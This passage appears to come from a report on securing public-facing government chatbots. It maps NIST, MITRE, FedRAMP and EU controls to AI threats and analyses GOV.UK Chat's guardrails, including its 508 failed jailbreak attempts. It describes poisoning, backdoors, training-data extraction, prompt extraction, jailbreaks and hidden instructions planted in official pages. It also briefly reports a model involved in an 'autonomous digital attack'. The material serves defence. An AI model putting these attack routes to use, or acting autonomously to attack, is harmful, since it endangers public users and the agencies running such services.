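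Assessors then read the documents, interview staff and test the controls. One try is usually enough to show that a blocked account stays blocked, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If an extraction prompt makes the model reveal a confidential letter once in 1,000 tries on average, an assessor who enters the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing the leak.

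The agency lists the flaws it intends to fix in a plan of action with dates. This works for an unpatched server but not for a possible backdoor in a bought model, because nobody can promise to remove it by a given date. The official has to accept that risk openly, ask for a safer design or refuse authorisation. To decide, they need test results, such as how many planted records leaked and which kinds of trigger the backdoor scan could detect, and not just a statement that the vendor "addresses" poisoning.

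### Four controls applied to a language model

**Access to training data (AC-6, least privilege).** In an ordinary system, this control gives each employee only the access their job requires. In a draft outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), NIST (2026) extends it to software. Training programs and other services get their own identities, and each can reach only certain datasets. If the same rule were applied to a chatbot, the fine-tuning program could read only the approved letters, and the public website's account couldn't read them at all.

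These permissions protect the files but not what the model has learned from them. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the agency must treat the model as sensitive too. Applied strictly, their rule would keep a model fine-tuned on confidential letters away from the public. The rule is blunt, since some models leak very little, but it is a sensible default until the agency has tested its own model.

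**Input checks (SI-10, information input validation).** A chatbot has to accept almost any sentence, so it cannot enforce a correct format the way a web form does when it rejects a date of birth that contains letters. Software can still limit the length of questions, restrict the types of file users upload and remove hidden text. A stricter version of the control, SI-10(5), accepts input only from trusted sources. It suits the document store much better than users' questions, because the agency chooses what goes into the store.

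For a related control on malicious code, NIST suggests looking for commands in a model's input, much as software detects SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in text entered into a form. The comparison works poorly for chatbots because language models, unlike databases, can't receive commands and data separately.

The supply-chain provenance control (SR-4) requires a record of where each component came from and who changed it. For a chatbot, the record should cover the foundation model's version and hash, the tokenizer, the embedding model, and the author of each fine-tuning example. SR-4 isn't in the standard baselines, so staff have to add it. Even then, the record usually stops at the foundation model, because the agency can't trace the web pages it was trained on.

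**Query logging (AU-2, event logging).** Ordinary logs record events such as failed logins and changes to files. A chatbot's log also needs to include the question, the answer, the passages retrieved, the model version and any guardrail that was triggered. In the Pop Quiz attack, each question may look normal, so reviewers have to look for patterns, such as hundreds of users asking the model to continue similar letters.

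### Where no ordinary control fits

Many security controls restrict who may do something. That doesn't help against membership inference or extraction, because the attacker is allowed to ask questions and the model is supposed to answer them. SC-7(10), a control against data theft, normally involves watching for unusual transfers out of a network, but a memorised paragraph leaves as an ordinary answer. NIST's outline extends the control to training data that leaks through use of the model and suggests testing for such leaks, but the moderate baseline doesn't include the control.

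The listed controls are even less suited to detecting backdoors. Antivirus tools look for harmful code, but a backdoor is a pattern spread through the model's parameters. Integrity checks confirm only that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. Vulnerability scanners compare software with lists of known flaws, and no such list exists for secret triggers. These tools are still worth using on the software around the model, which can have ordinary security holes.

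The catalogue contains one control aimed directly at inference attacks, SI-19(6) (differential privacy). But it doesn't set a value for $\varepsilon$, so an agency could claim to meet it with a value too high to guarantee anything useful. The security plan should state the value and whether it applies to each letter or each person.

### NIST's unfinished AI lists

NIST is trying to fill these gaps with overlays. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of technology by selecting controls, changing them and adding guidance. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026.

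The outline describes a series of five reports. The first explains the method, and the others cover predictive AI, generative AI, developers and AI agents. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

In early December 2026, the project's page still showed no published overlay for generative models, the kind that a chatbot uses. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST therefore renamed its project in October, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It left earlier documents unchanged, so agency staff need to search for both terms to find old and new documents.

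The January outline is useful in the meantime, though its examples are predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. It works through 11 controls and proposes 48 more, including output filtering and penetration testing. It assumes that the agency already has the moderate baseline, so a small agency without it would have to start there. NIST also asked whether it should add controls that the catalogue lacks.

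NIST's other project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader. The preliminary draft, published for comment in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and stopping attacks that use AI. The first of these is the most relevant to a chatbot. The profile can help an agency set priorities, but assessors will still need specific controls to test.

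### What SAFE-AI adds

MITRE published SAFE-AI in April 2025 because NIST had not yet issued guidance on securing AI systems. SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and links them to threats against four parts of a system: its environment, software platform, model and data. It also gives assessors questions to ask in interviews. Agencies can use it now, although it is not official government policy.

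The guide also describes the residual risk that the authorising official has to accept after an agency applies the controls. The table gives some examples.

| Threat | Some of the controls listed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Network boundary protection, system monitoring, input checks | The trusted data used for checking may be incomplete or unrepresentative |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Limits on information flow, least privilege, protection of stored data | Staff may not find every route by which information can leak |
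| A compromised model from a supplier | Supplier reviews, provenance | A trusted supplier may not know that an attacker has compromised its model |
| Theft or copying of the model | Access restrictions, encryption | Public documents and normal use may reveal how the model works |

The controls for data poisoning show the guide's main weakness. They can protect a fine-tuning dataset the agency holds, but they do nothing about a web page that someone poisoned before the vendor collected it, so an agency that applied all of them would still need evidence about the foundation model.

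### The joint guidance on AI data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued more detailed advice on data. The advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), covers three risks: the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift.

To protect the data supply chain, the agencies recommend signing a dataset when it arrives, storing it in a database where nobody can silently change old entries, and having each editor sign their own revisions. If the database fails its certificate check before training, staff should stop and audit it. These rules suit fine-tuning data and the history of a document store, but staff must still be able to delete outdated information, such as last year's benefit rates, from the live store.

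Web data needs different precautions depending on how developers collect it:

- For datasets that are lists of web addresses, developers should compare each download with a hash from the time the list was made. The comparison reveals whether a new owner has changed the content.
- Sites such as Wikipedia publish copies of their pages at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before the copy and leave editors no time to correct it. The remedy is to vary the timing or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.
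- General web crawls have no trusted original to compare with. The agencies suggest trusting information only when it appears on many sites.

An agency that copies approved pages into its store at midnight every night has the same weakness as Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots, because an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The agency can vary the time or hold changes for review. Requiring agreement between many sites is weaker protection, because automated software can post the same false comment on thousands of them.

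The agencies advise customers buying a model to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that its training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate has limited value because it doesn't cover compromised material that nobody has detected. The guidance also mentions a better option, which is to request evidence that the developer's filters work, such as test results.

Before every round of training, developers should guard against poisoned data by looking for statistical outliers, removing false information and near-duplicates, and securing the software that prepares the data. The guidance also suggests combining several models so that one poisoned model doesn't decide the answer, but this helps only if the models were trained on different data.

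Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean data barely slows an attacker, so finding and removing poisoned examples is much more useful than diluting them. This weakens the agencies' earlier suggestion to add clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones when there are few of them.

Data drift is a gradual change in what users ask or in the facts behind the answers, such as when users ask about a new benefit that the training data didn't cover. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, checking data quality and updating the model regularly. They add that slow change is usually drift, while sudden change is more likely to be an attack.

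The speed at which a government chatbot's answers change is a reasonable first clue to whether it has been attacked, but it can mislead staff. Many correct answers change overnight when new benefit rates take effect, but an attacker could plant just one false page a week. Staff should therefore compare a changed answer with the official rule and check the document store's version history before deciding what caused the change.

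### FedRAMP's fast track for staff chatbots

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses a cloud service once, and agencies can then reuse the evidence instead of assessing the whole service themselves. Its newer process, 20x, relies more on automated checks and doesn't require an agency to sponsor the vendor first. The General Services Administration expected 20x to cut the time needed from months to a few weeks.

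In August 2025, FedRAMP began to give some AI services priority. According to FedRAMP (2025), a service had to meet five criteria:

- It offers business features such as single sign-on, permissions based on a user's role, and usage analytics.
- It guarantees data separation. Any model information that comes from training on a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
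- At least five of the 24 largest departments and agencies want it, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

FedRAMP limited the fast track to chatbots for "routine and repeated use by federal workers", and chose criteria to match. Single sign-on and role-based permissions help only when the agency knows its users, so they don't help with a chatbot open to anonymous members of the public. The demand test favours large general products over a small company's chatbot that covers one type of benefit.

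The data separation guarantee also assumes that the tool is for staff. It stops one customer from querying a model trained on another's data. If an agency fine-tunes a model on its own letters and puts it on a public website, an attacker can query it through that agency's own service, so the guarantee offers no protection. None of the five criteria requires a test for extraction or poisoning.

The first authorisations took longer than planned. FedRAMP expected OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to finish at the Low level by early November 2025, but lists its certification date as 9 January 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, received certification on 1 February at Class B, the new name for Low, according to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*.

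In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorisation under the 20x pilot for ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API, which lets other software use the company's models. FedRAMP finalised its 20x rules in June, Bennet (2026) reports in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*. In November, Perplexity became the first company to complete the full process at Class C, the class closest to the old Moderate level, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

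The certification extends beyond staff tools because it covers the API, which OpenAI says agencies can use to build "citizen service workflows", subject to their own authorisation decisions. An agency could reuse the evidence on how OpenAI secures its servers. It would still have to assess everything it added, including the document store, the guardrails and any fine-tuning, and test how the finished chatbot responds to hostile users.

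### A shared place to test models

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from different vendors side by side. Agencies can do this without exposing sensitive data, and the platform had no up-front cost, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). GSA has since decided to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

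For a public chatbot, the platform could make it easier to compare two vendors' models for backdoors and biases. The agency would still have to test the finished system, including its own fine-tuning and documents.

In March 2026, GSA agreed to work on evaluation with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which measures the capabilities and security of leading models. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run practical tests, and the two will produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the work will cover assessments before launch and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

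This could save small agencies a lot of work, since few can design a membership test or a backdoor search themselves. But the announcements describe USAi as a platform for federal staff, and neither mentions extraction or poisoning. An agency with a public chatbot should check whether the guidelines cover anonymous, hostile users before relying on them.

### Gaps in federal privacy guidance

The law also requires agencies to assess the effect on privacy before they buy or build a system that collects identifiable information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined whether OMB gives agencies enough help to do this for AI.

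GAO convened 12 experts for *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), and they identified 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges. The risks include data that is difficult to remove from an AI system and the disclosure of sensitive facts that a system infers. GAO then compared OMB's guidance with the 10 challenges that the guidance could reasonably address. The guidance provided direction on two (staff skills and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections) but didn't fully address the other eight.

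GAO also found that OMB doesn't specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. An agency could therefore complete a privacy assessment that covers stolen passwords and data retention without checking whether the model has memorised anyone's letter. GAO recommended that OMB close the gaps by updating its guidance or helping agencies share what they have learned. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

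The study shows that following OMB's memoranda is not enough. An agency can fix this by adding membership inference, extraction and leaks from the context to its own assessment template. The study measured what the guidance covers, not how many people's data leaked, so it doesn't show that agencies are handling AI badly.

### The European Union's rule

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand some of the same attacks. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must address poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define "confidentiality attacks", but the term plausibly includes membership inference and extraction.

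Article 15 names the threats more directly than the standard US baselines do, but it applies to fewer systems. A chatbot that assesses whether a particular person qualifies for benefits is probably high-risk, because the Act lists public authorities' use of AI to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, while one that only explains the rules probably isn't. The duty falls mainly on the system's provider, and an agency can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

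These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions. The Article sets no acceptable rate of leakage or poisoning, so a European agency, much like an American one, has to decide how much risk is too much.

### Monitoring after launch

Kressel and colleagues' claim that AI leaves the framework's monitoring step largely unaffected is hard to accept for a hosted model, which a vendor can replace without the agency changing anything. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to its authorised ChatGPT service in August 2026, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. The service kept its authorisation, but earlier tests for memorisation and backdoors provided little evidence about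 the new models.

NIST warns in its outline that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The same caution makes sense for chatbots, so an agency should repeat its security tests after changes to the system prompt, retrieval software or guardrails, as well as after model updates.

Daily tests for unannounced changes need care, because an average can hide a targeted attack. Suppose an agency asks its chatbot 500 fixed questions every day and normally gets 4% wrong answers, or 20. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is

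$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 4.4$$

An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 34 errors. A poisoned page that changed three answers about appeals would raise the average only to about 23, so the alarm would not go off. Software should also check the deadline, amount or link in each answer and alert staff when any of them changes.

Some changes are large enough to require reassessing the system's category. The next phase of America.gov will connect it to Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026). Signing in has the benefits and privacy drawbacks already described, and a stolen log would do much more harm if it contained names.

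The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a notice when it creates a system from which it retrieves information about people by name or another identifier. If the sign-in link lets staff look up a user's past questions this way, the logs may need such a notice. The agency should settle this before it turns on the link.

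## Checking a chatbot before launch: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions using guidance on GOV.UK, the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, has published many of the chatbot's design decisions and the results of two public pilots, so outsiders can see what GDS checked before launch and what it may have missed.

The fullest account is the transparency record that the Government Digital Service (GDS) published on 7 October 2025. It describes a four-week test, not the service that GDS later opened to everyone with the GOV.UK app. That service began quietly on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app then had 563,000 registered users.

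| | Test in October 2025 | Service launched in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Up to 2,000 people; 641 had access | Any signed-in app user who opts in |
| Language model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude; the launch announcement gives no version |
| Pages it answers from | About 100,000 | About 80,000 |

The record is a good guide to the chatbot's design, but it is weak evidence about the model and settings the public uses now.

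### From question to answer

In the 2025 version, a question went through five steps:

1. Software searched it for phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar patterns. If it found one, it rejected the question and told the user. It saved only questions that passed.
2. A language model checked whether the question was a jailbreak attempt and sorted the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance could answer.
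3. The software retrieved passages on the same topic and moved those from more current and relevant kinds of document up the list.
4. Claude wrote an answer from those passages.
5. A second call to a language model checked the draft for personal data, illegal advice, political rhetoric and other unwanted content. The user then saw the answer with links to its sources.

GDS runs Claude inside its own Amazon account on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from different developers. Only the conversations are private in what the record calls a private instance. *About GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) says the model is the same one that powers Anthropic's public chatbot. Anthropic can't see the questions or the passages, so it couldn't train on them even if a contract allowed it. But because the model is widely available, attackers can practise on it elsewhere, where GDS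 can't see their attempts.

GDS doesn't train or fine-tune the model. Its staff have collected questions with ideal answers, but they use them only for testing.

The website has over 700,000 pages, which GDS narrowed to about 100,000 for the chatbot's index by leaving out document types likely to contain personal data. The filter relies on each document's metadata (labels such as its type), so a page of a permitted type can still contain someone's name. In the record, GDS mentions a paper on how well the filter works but gives no error rate. Missing some personal data would matter less than leaking a letter, because every page in the index is already public.

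The pattern checks on questions catch a card number but not a sentence such as "I live at 12 Elm Road and I have just lost my job". Users agree not to enter personal data, but people with urgent problems often enter it anyway. One reader with a visa problem posted a passport number and an application number in a comment under the launch announcement. Both numbers have since been blanked out. GDS does not include either type of number in its listed examples of patterns.

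The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the answer check after testers posing as attackers found problems in 2024 that GDS didn't think better instructions could fix. *Output guardrails* (GDS, 2024) explains that the team put all the rules into one request to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it used at the time, because separate requests would have been slower and more expensive. The team knew that such a complex prompt might fail. It was also willing to miss some bad answers in a closed pilot, and was more concerned about blocking good ones. That was reasonable for a small trial, but a public service needs a stricter standard, and GDS has not published how often the check makes either kind of mistake.

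The record lists only one language model for these tasks, so the checker was probably Claude again with different instructions. A model from another developer would be less likely to fail on the same inputs, though it would add cost and another supplier.

The answer check also slows the chatbot down. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, GDS, 2026) reports that an answer takes 10.7 seconds on average and that users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest. It would then have to redesign some of its guardrails, because users could read part of an answer before the finished version was checked.

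### Checks before release

GDS completed three formal checks in September 2025, before the app test:

- A data protection impact assessment examines how a use of personal data could harm people and how to reduce the risk.
- Secure by Design is the government's framework for building security into a service from the start.
- An IT Health Check has specialists look for weaknesses that an attacker could use to break in.

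The IT Health Check also included jailbreak tests, and GDS ran others with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Both sets of testers found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. GDS worked with AISI again before the 2026 release. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence also took part in red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

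GDS increased the number of users in stages. After a first test in 2023, it ran a web pilot from November 2024 in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the app test, 641 people asked another 2,670 questions. The chatbot then ran for seven weeks without publicity, while staff watched how over 7,800 people used it. The staged approach limited how many people an early mistake could affect and gave GDS time to change the design between stages.

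GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content. Many of the failures were incomplete rather than false. The 90% is therefore a demanding measure of quality, but it doesn't measure security, because the questions didn't come from people trying to corrupt the answers.

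### What 508 failed jailbreaks prove

Users tried to jailbreak the chatbot 508 times during the two pilots, or about once in every 52 questions. The Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped every attempt.

Suppose each attempt had the same chance $p$ of success and no attempt affected another. The chance that all 508 would fail is $(1-p)^{508}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

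$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/508} \approx \frac{3}{508} \approx 0.6\%$$

(The 3 is a rounded value of $-\ln 0.05$.)

Even under these assumptions, the result doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 120 tries. If users of the new service attempted jailbreaks as often as pilot users did, its first 15,000 questions included about 290 attempts, of which one or two would have worked at that success rate.

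The true limit is higher because the attempts were not all against the same system. Early versions used OpenAI's models and the later phase used Claude, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). GDS doesn't give the number of attempts for each pilot. If attempts were proportional to the questions in each pilot, only about 51 were against the Claude version, and 51 failed attempts give an upper limit of about 5.7%. Each later change of model weakens the evidence further.

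Attackers also differ in skill. Many of the 508 attempts may have come from curious people who typed one or two well-known tricks and gave up. A determined attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the attempts are neither alike nor independent. Suppose, for illustration, that only 8 of the 508 came from skilled attackers. Eight failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 31% for such attackers.

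*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at AISI had broken the safeguards of every leading model they tested. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That is a big improvement, but at one attempt a minute, seven hours allows 420 attempts, fewer than the 508 GDS recorded in both pilots. In the book-extraction experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a request to GPT-4.1 succeeded only after 5,179 versions, so a tester who stopped at 508 would have recorded only failures.

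These results are for models alone, and GOV.UK Chat adds checks before and after the model answers. An attacker has to get past all the checks at once, which should take longer. How much longer depends on whether the same trick works on more than one check.

The number of successes may also be wrong. GDS doesn't explain how it counted attempts, but the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a checker that labels each question as a jailbreak attempt or not. If GDS counted only the questions that this checker flagged and blocked, the success rate had to be zero. An attempt that the checker missed would appear in the data as an ordinary question.

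The answer check, automated monitoring and staff reviews could also have caught such a question. In the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, about 4.5% of the total. If 12 jailbreaks had succeeded unnoticed, a random sample of that size would have had a 57% chance of containing none of them.

The 508 failures are therefore good evidence that casual misuse rarely works, but they are little help in judging what a skilled attacker could do. The tests with AISI are more relevant, and GDS could make them more informative by publishing how many hours the testers spent, what they tried to make the chatbot do and which version they attacked.

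For now, a successful jailbreak would do limited harm. The chatbot can only write text, it has no access to anyone's case file, and the person who sees the bad answer is usually the one who attempted the jailbreak. The main damage would be an embarrassing screenshot. But GDS is also experimenting with AI that acts on a user's behalf. If the chatbot could submit a form or change an address, even a 0.6% jailbreak success rate would be too high, and the existing tests would not be enough.

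### What an inference attack could reveal

GDS has not trained the model on any government records, so an attacker can't use membership inference to find out who wrote to a department, and can't extract the letters. This protection is the strongest part of the design and doesn't depend on guardrails.

The attacker could still try to extract text from Anthropic's training data, some of which may come from GOV.UK. GDS left roughly 600,000 pages out of the index, so the chatbot can't retrieve them. But those pages are still on the public web, where developers collect text, and the model may have memorised parts of them. GDS also instructs the model to ignore its training data, which helps keep ordinary answers close to the guidance but doesn't remove anything from the model's parameters.

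The chatbot's instructions, or prompts, are another target. The Government Digital Service has made most of the chatbot's code public but keeps the prompts private because its tests showed that they would give attackers a significant advantage (*Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). This makes sense, but attackers can also try to get the model to repeat its prompts, so the guardrails should work even if the prompts leak.

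The logs are a more valuable target than the model. Under the October 2025 rules, GDS keeps each question and answer for 12 months, along with details of the model's responses. Users most often ask about tax, driving and benefits, and their questions may describe debts, driving bans or illnesses. If people kept asking questions at the same rate as in the seven weeks before the official launch, a year's logs would contain about 110,000 questions, and publicity has probably increased that rate.

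A sign-in code links each person's questions, so a few ordinary details given over several months, such as a town, a job and a new baby, might identify someone even if no single question does. GDS explains in its privacy notice that clearing the history on a phone doesn't delete the server's copy.

GDS encrypts the database, restricts access to staff who need it and records who uses the administration system. It also analyses the conversations in BigQuery, a Google data service, so it has to protect them there too. Staff need logs for investigations, but most investigations don't need a year of conversations linked to one person. GDS could reduce the risk by removing the sign-in code from the logs after a month or two, though users would then lose their older chat history.

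### Who can change the answers

When a department publishes or edits a page, the publishing system sends a message and the chatbot's software automatically replaces that page's passages in its index. According to the Government Digital Service's *Message Queue consumption*, the software checks that the page is of a supported type, in English and not withdrawn. It doesn't check whether the text is true and relies on the website's publishing process for that, so anyone who can publish guidance on GOV.UK can change the chatbot's answers.

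Several thousand civil servants published on GOV.UK in 2023, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we ran a discovery for GOV.UK publishing permissions* (2023). People with new accounts on Whitehall Publisher, the most popular publishing tool, can only write drafts. Editors can publish, and they normally review one another's work. The Government Digital Service's *Publish standard content types* explains that in rare urgent cases, an editor may publish their own draft without a review if they give a reason. The system then marks the page "not reviewed", and another editor should read it as soon as possible.

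The index software's listed conditions don't include that review, so a false deadline from a stolen editor account could reach the chatbot within minutes, before a second person has seen it. GDS could keep unreviewed pages out of the index, but the chatbot would then go on giving the old answer during an emergency, when the new one matters most. A better compromise would be to hold back only unreviewed changes to payment links, bank details and phone numbers, which are the most useful to a criminal.

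The 2023 study, based partly on research with 14 people in 7 departments, found that some departments wanted to make urgent changes with less involvement from GDS. Faster publishing is good for the website, but it also lets an attacker do more with a stolen account. The study also found a need for temporary permissions, for example to cover staff on leave. If these expired automatically, attackers would have fewer forgotten accounts to steal.

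Automatic updates also spread corrections quickly. When a department withdraws a page, the software deletes that page's passages from the index. But if the software hits an error that its developers didn't anticipate, it discards the message about the change and doesn't try again. The chatbot could then keep answering from an outdated page until someone repairs the fault. GDS could find such pages by regularly comparing the index with the live website.

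The accuracy tests offer little protection against a tampered page, because GDS checks the facts in an answer against GOV.UK itself. About 10% of answers already fall short of the accuracy standard, so a few poisoned ones would be hard to spot among them.

The chatbot doesn't search the open web, and the record lists typed questions as its only input from users, so outsiders can't plant text through uploaded files. To hide an instruction in a source, an attacker would first have to get it onto an official page.

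An attacker could also poison Anthropic's training data, which GDS doesn't control. The record's entry on the model's architecture only links to Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4, and GDS doesn't report searching for backdoors. GDS can't scan the model's weights because the model runs on Bedrock. The team also tested open-source models, whose weights it could have scanned, but chose Claude for its accuracy at an acceptable speed. That choice is sensible given how little the scans can rule out. GDS has also shown that it can change suppliers, which would help if anyone found a backdoor in Claude.

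### What the published tests leave out

In the record's section on risks, GDS lists only two: jailbreaking and inaccurate answers. Its tests concentrate on the same two.

| Attack | What GDS has published |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking by a user | Tests with AISI and in the IT Health Check; 508 failed attempts in the pilots |
| Breaking into servers or logs | An IT Health Check, without detailed results |
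| Getting the chatbot to reveal personal data | Descriptions of the filters, without error rates |
| Extracting the prompts | A decision to keep them private, without a measured success rate |
| Extracting Anthropic's training data, or membership inference against it | No test mentioned |
| A false or tampered page on GOV.UK | No test mentioned |
| An instruction hidden in an official page | No test mentioned |
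| A backdoor in Claude | No test mentioned |

GDS or AISI may have run some of these tests without publishing them, since detailed results could help attackers. The two tests involving official pages would be easy to add. Staff could put a page with false information and a page with a harmless hidden instruction into a private copy of the index, then measure how often the chatbot repeats the false information or follows the instruction.
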